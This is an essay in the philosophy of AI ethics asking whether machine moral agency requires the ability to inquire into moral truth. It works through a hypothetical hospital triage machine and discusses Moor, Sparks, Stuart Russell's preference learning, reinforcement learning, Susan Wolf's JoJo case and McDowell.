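# Does Moral Agency in Machines Require the Ability to Inquire into Moral Truth?

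## The question and what its terms mean

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Adult humans are the standard example. Whether a machine could be one depends on what moral agency requires. One proposal, the inquiry requirement, is that a moral agent must be capable of ethical inquiry that aims at moral truth. On this view, a machine that always behaved well would still not be a moral agent if it could never ask whether the things it treats as important really are important.

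Some philosophers think the requirement is too strong, because noticing morally relevant facts and letting them guide one's decisions is enough for moral agency. Others base moral agency on behaviour or on a being's place in social practice. Some philosophers also hold that no machine could inquire into ethics, and anyone who accepts both that view and the requirement must conclude that no machine is a moral agent.

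### A hospital machine

A hypothetical case helps distinguish these positions. A hospital has fewer beds than people who need them. For years its staff ranked patients by hand, weighing how ill each patient was, how much a bed would help and how much pain they were in. Engineers then trained a machine on the record of those decisions, and it now does the ranking.

The staff gave too little weight to the pain of one group of patients, and none of them noticed. Suppose the records state everyone's pain correctly, so the staff knew how much these patients suffered but let it count for less. Their fault was then moral, and better measurement would not have corrected it. The machine learned this fault along with everything else, though most of its rankings are good.

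### What people mean by a "moral machine"

Sometimes they mean only that the machine does what is morally required. The hospital machine does this for most patients but fails one group. Engineers often have this sense in mind. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that several authors borrow the word "agent" from software engineering, and that questions of rights and responsibility then do not arise. Sparks similarly observes in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that machine ethicists often apply the phrase "moral judgment" to any judgment with moral consequences, including a risk score or a diagnosis. Asking whether machines can make moral judgments in this sense means asking whether people can trust them with the task.

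Acting for moral reasons is more demanding. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an action, as a patient's pain counts in favour of giving her a bed. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes a toddler who shares his toys solely so that the other children will play with him. He follows a moral norm, but he would refuse to share if refusing got him more playtime. Semler concludes that following norms is too weak a test and that a moral agent needs moral concepts, some grasp of right and wrong. The hospital machine moves patients up the list when their recorded pain is higher. The list alone doesn't show whether the pain is a reason for the machine or only a number that correlated with the staff's past choices.

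Semler separates responsibility from the capacity to act wrongly. Someone whom others force to steal a coworker's dog has done wrong, though it would be unreasonable to blame him for it. Semler extends this point from single acts to whole agents, arguing that children, and on some accounts psychopaths, can act wrongly without being accountable for it. To the objection that a child is simply a less responsible agent, Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, whereas a being either is or is not the kind of thing whose acts can be morally wrong. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* takes the more usual view that anything subject to moral standards is accountable under them, and treats this as comparatively uncontroversial.

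If Semler is right, the inquiry requirement could apply to one kind of agent but not the other. Perhaps a being must be able to question its values before anyone can fairly blame it, but can do wrong without that ability. The requirement as it stands concerns agents in the full sense. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) uses roughly the same sense, in which a moral agent can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible.

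A moral agent is also different from a moral patient, which is a being that others can wrong. A newborn, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Semler reports the common view that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but finds no obvious reason to rule out an agent that nobody can wrong. So one can ask whether the hospital machine is a moral agent without first deciding whether anyone owes it anything.

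### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The best-known classification of machines in this area comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. He sets it out with examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

| Kind | What makes something an agent of this kind | Moor's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time; robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders |
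| Implicit ethical agent | Its design has ethical considerations built in, typically safety or security | Warning devices in aircraft; cash machines that check the balance and pay out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies and processes ethical information, decides what to do in varied situations and works out conflicts between principles | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act |
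| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgments and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something) | Normal adult humans |

The hospital machine is plainly an ethical impact agent. It is probably an implicit one too, though a mixed case: Moor allows for machines with a built-in vice, such as a computer that a virus causes to send spam, and the discounted pain is such a vice. It is harder to say whether the machine is also an explicit ethical agent. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. He also hoped that a machine handing out disaster aid might decide whom to help first more fairly than people do. To do that, a machine would need a source of fairness other than people, and the hospital machine has none.

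Moor says that explicit ethical agents, his third kind, act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". This is his version of acting for moral reasons. Semler thinks that only the fourth kind matches what philosophers mean by a moral agent. The inquiry requirement sets a different boundary from either of these. Asimov's robots reason from their laws, which specify which law takes priority in a conflict, but Moor does not describe the robots asking whether the laws are right. A robot like that would be an explicit ethical agent but would fail the inquiry requirement. It isn't obvious that adding consciousness and free will would be enough to meet the requirement, since a conscious and free being might still take all its values for granted.

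### Ethical inquiry, tracking and moral truth

Ethical inquiry is trying to find out what is right or good while treating one's present view as possibly mistaken. The hospital machine may use a great deal of computation to work out a ranking from the weights it has learned, but it never examines whether those weights are right. A nurse who pauses over the list and wonders whether these patients' pain ought to count for less has begun to inquire, even if she goes no further.

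Tracking moral truth means holding moral views that are right because of a dependable link to what makes them right, not by luck. The machine correctly gives full weight to most patients' pain because the staff did. Had the staff discounted everyone's pain, the machine would have learned to do that instead. The weight it gives to pain is therefore only as dependable as the habits of the people it learned from, and those habits were bad for one group. Tracking moral truth and inquiring into it can each occur without the other. A person may inquire sincerely and end up further from the truth, and a well-brought-up person may hold sound views for dependable reasons without ever having examined them.

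What the truth in question would be is a matter of dispute, and three positions will be enough to begin with.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses the term more broadly, for the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. It treats independence from human thought as a further commitment that only some accounts include. A realist in the narrower sense holds that discounting one group's pain is a mistake even if everybody, including that group, approves of it.

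Constructivism makes moral truth depend on what agents would accept if they reasoned properly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* defines it very broadly, as the view that facts about what people believe, desire or choose determine whether a judgment about what to do is correct. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) appeals to what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. These conditions matter because the hospital staff's agreement on their rankings doesn't show that they would have agreed had they reasoned well.

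Expressivism is the view that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval and do not primarily describe facts. A. J. Ayer, a forerunner of the view, proposed a way of translating moral sentences in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that his translations leave out the words "is wrong" altogether. An expressivist who says that the staff were wrong to discount the pain is mainly expressing disapproval of their discounting it.

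### The argument for the inquiry requirement

The case for the requirement runs in four steps.

1. A moral agent must be sensitive to moral values.
2. To be sensitive to them as values, it must be able to ask whether what seems valuable is so.
3. To ask that is to inquire into moral truth.
4. So a moral agent must be capable of inquiry into moral truth.

The argument works only if "sensitive" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2. A smoke alarm is sensitive to smoke but has no notion of danger. Similarly, the hospital machine responds to pain, which matters, but it may have no notion of anything mattering. If step 1 requires only this kind of sensitivity, the argument fails, because step 2 is about sensitivity to values *as* values. Defenders of the argument need the stronger reading of step 1, on which a moral agent must both react to pain and take it to matter.

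The argument then depends mostly on step 2. The reasoning behind this step is that regarding something as valuable means regarding it as something one could be wrong about. A being that cannot tell "I give this little weight" from "this deserves little weight" has settings or preferences, and it is hard to see what would make them values. G. E. Moore's open question argument starts from the related observation that whatever natural property a thing has, such as being pleasant, it always makes sense to ask whether the thing is good. Many philosophers now doubt the conclusion Moore drew about the meaning of moral words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, but step 2 needs only the observation. Sparks defends something close to steps 2 and 3, although his subject is what would make a general-purpose AI good, not moral agency as such.

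Opponents dispute different steps of the argument. Those who base moral agency on behaviour or social role deny step 1, or accept it only in the smoke-alarm sense. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, for example, require a moral agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, while Mark Coeckelbergh asks whether it appears to people as a morally responsible agent. Semler calls such views revisionist because they change the concept of moral agency to include machines, and complains that they often don't explain why the concept needs changing.

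Other philosophers can accept step 1 in its strong form and deny step 2. They hold that an agent needs only to be responsive to moral reasons, which means noticing morally relevant facts, counting them as reasons, and changing its decision when they change. Some also require moral understanding, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong, good enough to explain it and to judge new cases. Semler requires both, together with the capacity for action and the possession of moral concepts, but does not list the ability to doubt one's own values as a separate requirement. On a view like this, an agent can take pain to matter and act well on that basis without being able to wonder whether it matters. Moral deference, which is taking a moral judgment from someone else instead of reaching it oneself, also challenges step 2, because many people who seem to be moral agents got their values that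 way.

The dispute over moral truth concerns step 3. An expressivist can agree that a moral agent must be able to question what it values, but describe this questioning as a review of the agent's attitudes that doesn't arrive at any truth. A constructivist can accept step 3 if "moral truth" means whatever conclusions proper reasoning would reach. The constructivist philosopher Christine Korsgaard also comes close to step 2, because she holds that humans can step back from their thoughts and desires and question whether these are legitimate. But she denies that good moral reasoning tracks facts that existed before the reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

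The argument makes the ability to inquire into ethics a condition for moral agency in machines. Those who think machines lack this ability can accept every step, add that premise, and conclude that machines cannot be moral agents.

### Capacity and success

The conclusion in step 4 is about what an agent is capable of. It does not require a moral agent to spend its time inquiring or to get the right answer. In arguing about consciousness, Semler distinguishes having the capacity for moral agency from exercising it on a given occasion. Semler also holds that moral agents need neither a complete picture of morality nor a correct moral theory, and Sparks calls moral judgments fallible.

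People often get moral questions wrong, so it would be odd to say that having the capacity to inquire into moral truth requires using it or reaching the right answer. The hospital staff could have asked whether they were being fair to the patients whose pain they discounted, but they didn't, and they got the answer wrong. They were still moral agents, which is why it makes sense to blame them. If one doctor had raised the question, thought hard about it and decided that discounting the pain was justified, she would have used the capacity and still been wrong.

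The machine's rankings therefore cannot show whether it is a moral agent. Its bad rankings do not rule out moral agency, since the staff produced the same ones. The requirement is that the machine be able to raise the question of the discounted pain. Engineers' ability to retrain it does not count in its favour, because they would be doing the inquiring when they noticed the fault, decided that it was a fault and changed the training data, even though the machine would end up with better weights.

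## The case that a moral agent must be able to ask what is right

Defenders of the inquiry requirement can draw on Jacob Sparks's account of moral judgment. If moral agents must be able to make moral judgments, and making a moral judgment involves being able to ask whether one's own aims are right, then moral agents must be able to ask that question.

### Following a theory and judging for oneself

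Engineers who want a moral machine sometimes start by choosing a moral theory for it to follow, such as utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much well-being as they can, or a contractualist theory, which tells them to follow rules that everyone could agree to. The usual worry is that nobody can state such a theory precisely enough to program it. Sparks has a different worry, which would remain even if the programming went perfectly.

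Suppose engineers give the hospital machine a single rule, which is to fill beds in whatever way saves the most expected years of life. A nurse asks whether it was right to turn away a man of eighty. If "right" means only "saves the most years" to the machine, it can only check its arithmetic. The nurse already knows that the ranking saves the most years. She is asking whether that is the right way to allocate beds, and the machine cannot represent that question.

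On Sparks's account, an agent like this makes no moral judgments, however well it behaves, because judging that an act is right requires being able to wonder whether it is right to do what one's theory recommends. People who believe a moral theory can meet this requirement. A convinced utilitarian thinks that maximising well-being is the correct answer to the question of what to do, and she understands her critics when they give another answer. The machine has a rule but cannot ask the question that she takes her theory to answer.

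Some philosophers, known as particularists, think that morality has no useful general principles. Engineers who agreed with them could train a machine to pick out right actions case by case, without giving it general rules. Sparks points out that such a machine might still make no judgments about what is right.

Sparks thinks the ability to wonder adds what he calls reflective distance. An agent can simply act on a desire, but one that can ask "yes, but would it be good?" treats the desired action as one option among others, which it may take or refuse. This distance gives the agent some freedom from its own inclinations, and also a standard outside them to live up to. The agent's answer to the question must affect what it does, though philosophers disagree about how a judgment could do this.

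### Moore's open question

Sparks's argument depends on there being more to "right" than any theory or description supplies. The best-known defence of such a claim is Moore's open question argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be the same as asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant, and anyone who understood the words would know the answer. But people who understand both words can doubt whether a bully's pleasure is good, so the words differ in meaning. Moore argued the same way about every other natural property and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

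Sparks similarly observes that every right act is right because of some ordinary fact about it, such as that it keeps a promise or relieves suffering. Yet a person who calls an act right because it keeps a promise is not repeating herself, so "right" must mean more than "keeps a promise". Everyone also recognises that keeping a promise is sometimes wrong.

The standard reply to Moore is that an open question shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, since both may still refer to the same property. A person who knows what the word "water" means can wonder whether water is H2O, and chemists had to discover that it is. In the same way, goodness might be pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences.

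That reply is effective against Moore's conclusion about what goodness is, but much weaker against Sparks's argument, which requires only a difference in what the agent is thinking. Chemists could discover that water is H2O because they could already identify the stuff in rivers and ask what it was. A device with an H2O detector and no other concept of water would find water reliably, but it could not have discovered that water is H2O. Similarly, if rightness turned out to be the satisfaction of preferences, whoever discovered this would first have needed to ask about rightness.

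But the reply also limits what Sparks can claim, because if some such identity holds, a machine that pursued the correct natural property would do what is right without ever asking what that is. So the openness of the question cannot by itself show that a machine must ask it to behave well.

A further difficulty is that questions can seem open even when the meanings of the words settle them. A student may understand every term in a theorem and still wonder whether it is true. Perhaps "right" has a correct definition so complicated that nobody recognises it as correct, and a machine that used this definition would mean by "right" what people mean. But nobody has found a definition that people agree on, so any definition engineers installed today would be a guess. If the guess was wrong, a machine unable to question it could not correct it.

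### Stuart Russell's proposal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a way to build safe machines without giving them a moral theory. He starts with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then lost his food, drink and daughter. According to Sparks, Russell takes the story to show that a machine pursuing any fixed objective can cause arbitrarily bad results. For example, a machine told to cure cancer might give everybody tumours to have more people to experiment on.

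Russell therefore wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Such a machine starts out uncertain what these preferences are and learns about them by watching how people behave. This avoids the risk of writing the objective down wrongly, since nobody has to write it down.

Sparks thinks this avoids only part of the problem, because people can want terrible things. At various times most people in a society have preferred to keep others subservient because of their race or sex, and Sparks adds that people today collectively prefer to treat animals horrifically. A machine that learned these preferences accurately would help satisfy them.

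Russell has considered people who enjoy the suffering of others. According to Sparks, he answers that satisfying such a person frustrates somebody else's preferences, so the machine will automatically give the cruel preference less effect. But this reduction may not be enough. Suppose ninety-nine people on a ward dislike the hundredth and would each get 1 unit of satisfaction from seeing her go without a bed, while she would lose 50. Her loss reduces the net gain from 99 to 49, which is still positive, so the machine denies her the bed. Sparks thinks the 99 units should not be counted at all, because evil preferences have no weight even if everyone shares them.

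An engineer could give malicious preferences a weight of zero. But she would have to decide which preferences are malicious, and the machine would adopt her answer to that moral question without being able to ask the question itself. A filter for malice also would not help in the original hospital case, because the staff bore those patients no ill will but gave their pain less weight without noticing.

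Sparks attributes the trouble to confusing whether something satisfies a preference with whether it is good. In a narrow task, one can sometimes replace "good" with something measurable. For a chess player trying to win, a good move is one that makes winning more likely. There is no agreed definition of success for filling hospital beds, even though it also looks like a narrow task. People who disagree about the rankings are often disagreeing about what the beds are for.

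A supporter of Russell could answer that the machine should satisfy the preferences people would have if they thought carefully. This version is less vulnerable to prejudice. But the machine would need some idea of what thinking carefully about pain and fairness involves, and probably no one could spell this out without taking a position on moral questions.

### What the hospital machine can learn by watching

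Suppose engineers rebuild the hospital machine on Russell's plan. It now uses the staff's decisions to test hypotheses about what they are trying to do, then ranks patients as it predicts the staff would want, rather than copying the old rankings directly. For simplicity, assume it has only two hypotheses, "staff rank by expected survival" and "staff rank by waiting time", each with a probability of 0.5.

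The machine now observes three decisions in which the staff give a bed to a newly arrived patient with good prospects ahead of someone who has waited longer. Each decision is four times as likely if the staff rank by survival as if they rank by waiting time. Using Bayes' rule, the machine multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the decision is under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each decision therefore multiplies by four the odds that the staff rank by survival rather than by waiting time.

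| Decisions observed | Odds, survival to waiting time | Probability of "staff rank by expected survival" | Probability of "staff rank by waiting time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | 0.015 |

After three decisions the probability of the survival hypothesis is 64/65, or about 0.985. The machine has learned quickly and, let us assume, correctly.

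"The staff's practice is wrong" does not appear in the table because it was never one of the machine's hypotheses. Its probability is effectively zero, and new evidence can only multiply that zero, so it stays at zero. A thousand more decisions would make the machine more certain of what the practice is without raising any doubt about whether the staff should follow it.

More detailed hypotheses about the staff would not change this. Suppose the engineers add the hypothesis that staff count this group's pain at half its real weight, and the machine assigns it a probability close to 1. We would criticise the staff for this bias. But the machine's aim is to rank patients as the staff want, so it treats the bias as an instruction and matches the staff's discount more closely than before.

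Russell admits that a machine of this kind might eventually become completely sure what people want. Sparks replies that even then, the machine should be able to ask whether it is right to pursue what they want.

### Adding moral hypotheses

The engineers could add the missing hypothesis by having the machine start with a probability of, say, 0.1 that the staff's practice is wrong, whatever that practice turns out to be. After the three decisions, this probability is still exactly 0.1. The staff were equally likely to make those choices whether ranking by survival is right or wrong, so the choices are no evidence either way.

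The machine's probability that the staff's practice is wrong changes if it starts with different probabilities for the two practices. Say it gives a 0.2 chance that ranking by survival is wrong and a 0.1 chance that ranking by waiting time is. Its overall probability starts halfway between these, at 0.15, and rises to about 0.198 after three decisions. It rises only because the machine has become more confident that the staff rank by survival. The machine still uses the engineers' figure of 0.2 for the chance that this practice is wrong, so it has learned nothing about ethics.

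To learn something moral, the machine would need evidence that is more likely if the practice is wrong than if it is right. A nurse's protest might be such evidence. If the machine treats a protest as three times as likely when a practice is wrong, then one protest raises the probability that the practice is wrong from 0.1 to 0.25. Using the number three means assuming that nurses tend to protest when a practice is wrong. In a hospital where the nurses shared the prejudice, they might protest when the neglected group's pain got its full weight, and the machine would become more confident that giving it full weight was wrong. The engineers could try to estimate the number from past protests, but they would need a list of which past practices were wrong, and somebody would have to make those judgments first.

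Inconsistency looks like better evidence. The machine might notice that the staff give full weight to everyone else's pain and can name no difference between the groups that they would accept as a reason for treating them differently. This evidence uses standards the staff already hold, but it still assumes that like cases deserve like treatment and that some differences between patients are irrelevant. Few people would reject those assumptions, but they are moral ones, and observing the staff's decisions would not supply them.

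A doctor who decides that the discount is unfair has no instrument that measures wrongness directly either. She also relies on protests, comparisons and principles, so the example does not prove that machines cannot inquire into ethics. But it shows that adding a hypothesis to the machine's list achieves little by itself. The machine also needs views about what counts as evidence on a moral question, and it must be able to revise them. If it cannot, the engineers have only moved the fixed objective to another part of the machine.

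Some moral possibilities may also be ones that nobody has listed. Sparks asks whether moral uncertainty can be expressed by spreading probability over a set of options, or whether it is something deeper. In the hospital case, the nurse may be the first person to think that this group's pain deserves full weight. Engineers could reserve some probability for "something not on the list", but applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how likely each hypothesis makes the evidence, and nobody can say how likely a protest would be under a hypothesis that has no content.

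### Machines that learn from reward

Sparks also looks for moral judgment in reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine acts, receives a reward and gradually learns to act so as to receive more. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Researchers in this field commonly assume that any goal amounts to maximising some suitably chosen reward. If that is true, and if doing what is right is a goal, then some reinforcement learner should be capable of moral judgment, though it is difficult to say which one.

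A fixed reward resembles a moral standard in that it shapes what a learner does and the learner does not choose it. But the learner cannot question the goal of getting more reward. Sparks finds the same limitation in machines trained to predict people's moral judgments, and he warns that they could also lock in the views that imperfect people held at one time. The original hospital machine did something like this when it learned the staff's rankings.

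A learner that is uncertain about its reward seems more promising to Sparks. Russell's machine is one such learner, but it could become certain after enough observation. So Sparks considers learners that never become certain, and asks what would keep them uncertain and how they should act despite their uncertainty.

Engineers could easily keep the machine uncertain for ever by never letting the probability it gives any hypothesis fall below 1 per cent, but it's hard to see what this would have to do with inquiry. A person who reserves 1 per cent for the possibility that she is wrong, as a matter of policy, is not wondering about anything. The nurse doubts the discount for a reason, and her doubt leads her to look more closely at how the staff treat these patients. Lasting uncertainty seems necessary for ethical inquiry but far from sufficient.

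Many reinforcement learners also have a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Sparks grants that this estimate resembles a moral judgment in that it both predicts and guides action. But the learner cannot use it to examine its own motives and decide which to endorse.

His last point is that in most applications such machines treat an action as something simple, such as a move in chess. When a person moves a piece, the move may be a blunder, a kindness to a child or part of a plan to hustle a stranger, depending on what she knows and intends. A clerk who moves a patient down the hospital's list may be making room for someone sicker or taking revenge for a complaint. A machine that records only the change of position cannot ask which of these happened, even though the moral question is about that.

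Sparks calls his remarks speculative and sees no reason to think that a machine with reflective distance is impossible. He shows that several familiar designs lack it, but he does not prove that every design must.

### What brings reflection to an end

If an agent can question any aim, it can also question the standard it used to judge that aim, then the standard it used to judge that standard, and so on. Sparks himself asks what can end this reflection, and leaves the question unanswered. A critic might conclude that no finite being could meet the inquiry requirement.

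One answer is that reflection ends in the agent's higher-order desires, which are desires about other desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people have these. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want that desire not to move her. According to Frankfurt, free will is the ability to form higher-order desires and have them take effect. He called beings who lack this ability "wantons", because whichever desire is strongest moves them. Watson (1982), in the introduction to *Free Will*, objects that a higher-order desire is only one more desire, with no special authority unless the person identifies with it. Someone could, he argues, be just as wanton about her higher-order desires as about her desire to smoke.

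The objection also applies to machines. Engineers could add a second program to the hospital machine to check the first program's weights. But the second program would need a criterion for checking them, and being in a second program would not make that criterion more likely to be right.

A more promising answer distinguishes the ability to question each of one's values in turn, while relying on the rest, from the ability to question all of them at once. The inquiry requirement needs only the first. Nobody has the second, since questioning every value at once would leave nothing to judge with. A doctor can test the discount against her idea of fairness today and examine her idea of fairness next year. She also doesn't need to finish her inquiry before she acts. Someone must get the bed tonight, so she acts on the best view she has and can return to the question tomorrow. The machine with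 a fixed reward, by contrast, could never have raised the question.

That avoids an endless regress, but an agent whose values are all bad may test each of them against the others and find nothing wrong.

### Susan Wolf and the dictator's son

Susan Wolf (1987) described an agent much like this in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*. She was examining theories by Frankfurt, Watson and Charles Taylor, which she grouped as the deep self view and thought had failed to explain what makes people responsible. According to Sider's *Wolf on Freedom*, the theories share the idea that people act freely if their desires control what they do and their deeper selves control those desires. For Frankfurt the deeper self consists of higher-order desires, for Watson of beliefs about what is good, and for Taylor of a character that the person can assess and redefine. The view explains why people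 under hypnosis are not free, and why small children, who have no deep selves yet, are not either.

Wolf's counterexample is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. He grows up at his father's side, admires him and adopts his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim, and nobody forces him to. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, his answer is a resounding yes.

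JoJo therefore has the self-control that the deep self view requires, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible for what he does, because it's unclear that anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. He can even step back and ask what kind of person he wants to be, but he could answer truthfully without considering whether torture is wrong. Similarly, if engineers let a reinforcement learner with a fixed reward choose between keeping that reward and taking another, it would have to compare the two by its current reward, and it would normally keep the one it has.

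In Wolf's view, JoJo lacks sanity, in a sense she adapts from the M'Naghten Rule, a legal test of whether defendants knew what they were doing and knew that it was wrong. Sider describes her condition as the ability to know the truth about both factual and moral matters. Wolf accepts that this condition makes slaveowners of the 1850s and Nazis of the 1930s less than fully responsible, since their societies strongly encouraged what they did. She rejects the explanation that JoJo's trouble is not having created his own deepest self, because nobody does that. When she questions the values her parents gave her, her parents also partly shaped the self that does the questioning.

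Her book *Freedom Within Reason* (1990) turns this into a general theory, the Reason View. Fischer and Ravizza's long review of the book, *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (1992), summarises the view as the claim that responsible people must be able to do the right thing for the right reasons, in accordance with what Wolf calls the True and the Good. Paul Russell's *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"* (2024) divides this ability into recognising what is right and doing it. One of Wolf's examples is Rose, a professor who watches television when she should be grading papers. Rose deserves blame because, unlike JoJo, she can see what she ought to do, and nothing prevents her from doing it.

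The hospital machine resembles JoJo in some ways. It learned its values from the people who trained it, one of those values is bad, and it has no way to find this out. If it were an agent at all, Wolf would have the same reason to excuse it.

Wolf's view is more demanding than the inquiry requirement in one respect. If JoJo sincerely and often asked whether torture is right, but his upbringing made him answer yes every time, he would meet the inquiry requirement. Wolf would still say that he lacked an ability that responsible people need.

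In another respect her view is more permissive. Paul Russell describes Wolf's example of a swimmer who saves a drowning child because the reasons to do so are so clear to her. On Wolf's view, people can deserve full praise for doing the right thing for the right reason even if they could not have done otherwise, so the swimmer would be no more responsible if she had also been able to refuse. The swimmer recognises what is right, and nothing in the example suggests that she stopped to ask. Wolf does value inquiry, and a review of *Freedom Within Reason* quotes her advice to cultivate "an open and active mind" so as to appreciate the True and the Good. But saying that inquiry helps people recognise the Good is weaker than saying that they must be able to inquire to be responsible.

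Fischer and Ravizza report that Wolf does not require responsible people to be aware of every possible reason, and that she thinks reason often leaves several courses of action acceptable. Two hospitals could rank patients differently without either being wrong. A machine that met her condition would need to recognise that discounting the pain is a mistake, but would not need to find the single best ranking.

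Her argument relies heavily on the judgment that JoJo is not responsible. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested whether other people share it. They gave each of three stories to a different group of 30 students at Bowling Green State University and asked how blameworthy JoJo was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

| Story | Average blame |
|---|---|
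| A cruel dictator, with no mention of his childhood | 5.8 |
| JoJo, brought up by a cruel dictator in a country with no outside contact | 4.77 |
| The same JoJo, who also spends a year abroad at 21 and sees leaders treat people with respect | 4.93 |

Knowing about JoJo's childhood led the students to blame him less, by a statistically significant amount, but none of those who read about his isolated upbringing thought him free of blame. The year abroad made no detectable difference, which surprised Faraci and Shoemaker, who had expected blame to rise with exposure to better values. They acknowledge that their sample may have been too small. A survey of students cannot establish what responsibility requires, but these responses count against Wolf's assumption that people naturally excuse JoJo.

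Faraci and Shoemaker also point out that not knowing something is different from being unable to know it. JoJo does not know that torture is wrong, but Wolf has not shown that he could not learn it. They suggest that the students blamed him because he should have taken his many chances to work it out, but blamed him less because his upbringing made this hard. They offer this as a defence of the deep self view, which they think needs no sanity condition. However, blaming someone for failing to work something out makes sense only if he could have done so. If their explanation is correct, the students blamed JoJo partly for not using an ability to find out what is right, which is very close to the ability the inquiry requirement demands.

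Their remaining objection is that Wolf's view makes moral facts part of the world, so that sane people can recognise them much as they recognise physical objects. Wolf considers her assumption about objective value modest, and Fischer and Ravizza report that she thinks it conflicts only with strongly anti-objectivist positions.

Why JoJo has an excuse, if he has one, also matters for what a moral agent needs. Wolf says people who do wrong deserve blame only if they could have done the right thing. Paul Russell notes that Fischer and Ravizza disagree. They think addiction or kleptomania excuses people because it damages their ability to recognise and respond to reasons, not because it leaves them without an alternative. If they are right, moral responsibility depends on how well an agent responds to reasons, and asking whether one's values are right may be only one way to do so. Huckleberry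 Finn, who helps a slave escape while believing it is wrong, seems to respond to a moral reason without asking that question.

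## The case that responding well to moral reasons is enough

Philosophers who generalise from cases like Huckleberry Finn's hold that a moral agent must be responsive to moral reasons but need not be able to question its own values. They therefore reject the claim, in step 2 of the argument for the inquiry requirement, that a being is sensitive to values as values only if it can question them.

### What responsiveness consists of

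Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. The first is noticing, by whatever means, which features of a situation are morally relevant. A nurse, for example, may see that a patient is in pain, read it in the notes or hear it from the patient's son. The second is counting such a feature as a reason for or against doing something. The third, which Semler calls regulative control, is changing one's decision when the reasons change.

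Semler's example is Aleks, who can take either of two paths home. Path A is quicker, but taking it will injure a bystander. Path B is slower and hurts nobody. If Aleks has the first ability, he notices that the injury is morally relevant. If he has the second, he also counts it against taking path A. The second ability doesn't guarantee the first, since a person may know that causing pain counts against an action but often fail to notice pain because he is bad at reading faces. Aleks would show the third ability if he took path B today but path A on a day when nobody was in the way. Regulative control also involves weighing competing reasons.

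The hospital machine appears to have something like the third ability. Suppose it adds 1 point to a patient's priority for each point of pain on a ten-point scale, but only half a point for patients in the neglected group. When a patient's pain rises from 4 to 8, her priority rises by 4 points, or by 2 if she belongs to that group, so the ranking responds to her pain either way. But if a clerk changed only the group recorded for a patient whose pain is 8, her priority would change by 4 points. The machine therefore also responds to group membership, which is no reason to rank a patient higher or lower. The staff had the same fault and were still moral agents, so the account cannot require perfect responsiveness.

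Noticing a relevant feature does not seem to require inquiry, and neither does regulative control, since an agent can change its decisions as the facts change without questioning how much weight it gives them. Counting something as a *moral* reason is harder to assess. Semler describes a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him, which is not a moral reason. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler argues that a chatbot is at best in this man's position if its training rewards it for replies that human raters like. Such a chatbot avoids racist replies because raters marked them down, and it would produce them if raters had marked them up.

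Children also learn from praise and scolding at first. In a brief remark, Semler says the difference is that they later become able to reflect critically on moral principles, and that only this ability could allow an AI system to recognise moral reasons as moral. If reflecting critically on a principle includes asking whether it is correct, then Semler's second ability requires something very close to inquiry. A defender of the three-part account could answer that people often reflect on a principle by working out what it implies, without doubting it. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* also sets a lower standard, on which an agent recognises a reason if the information functions as a reason when the agent evaluates its options. So Semler's account leaves it unclear whether an agent can respond to moral reasons without being able to question them.

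### Seeing what a situation requires

Followers of Aristotle explain more fully how someone could recognise moral reasons without questioning them. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) contrasts a kind person with a lioness defending her cubs. People call the lioness courageous only as a courtesy, because she acts from instinct. A kind person helps because the situation requires it, so he must be aware that it does. McDowell calls this awareness a sort of perception. The kind person need not have the concept of kindness, as long as he sees helping as "the thing to do".

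A kind person has to be able to tell when one person's right to something matters more than the fact that a decision will upset someone else. Kindness therefore depends on a sense of fairness, and McDowell concludes that the virtues are all parts of a single complex sensitivity.

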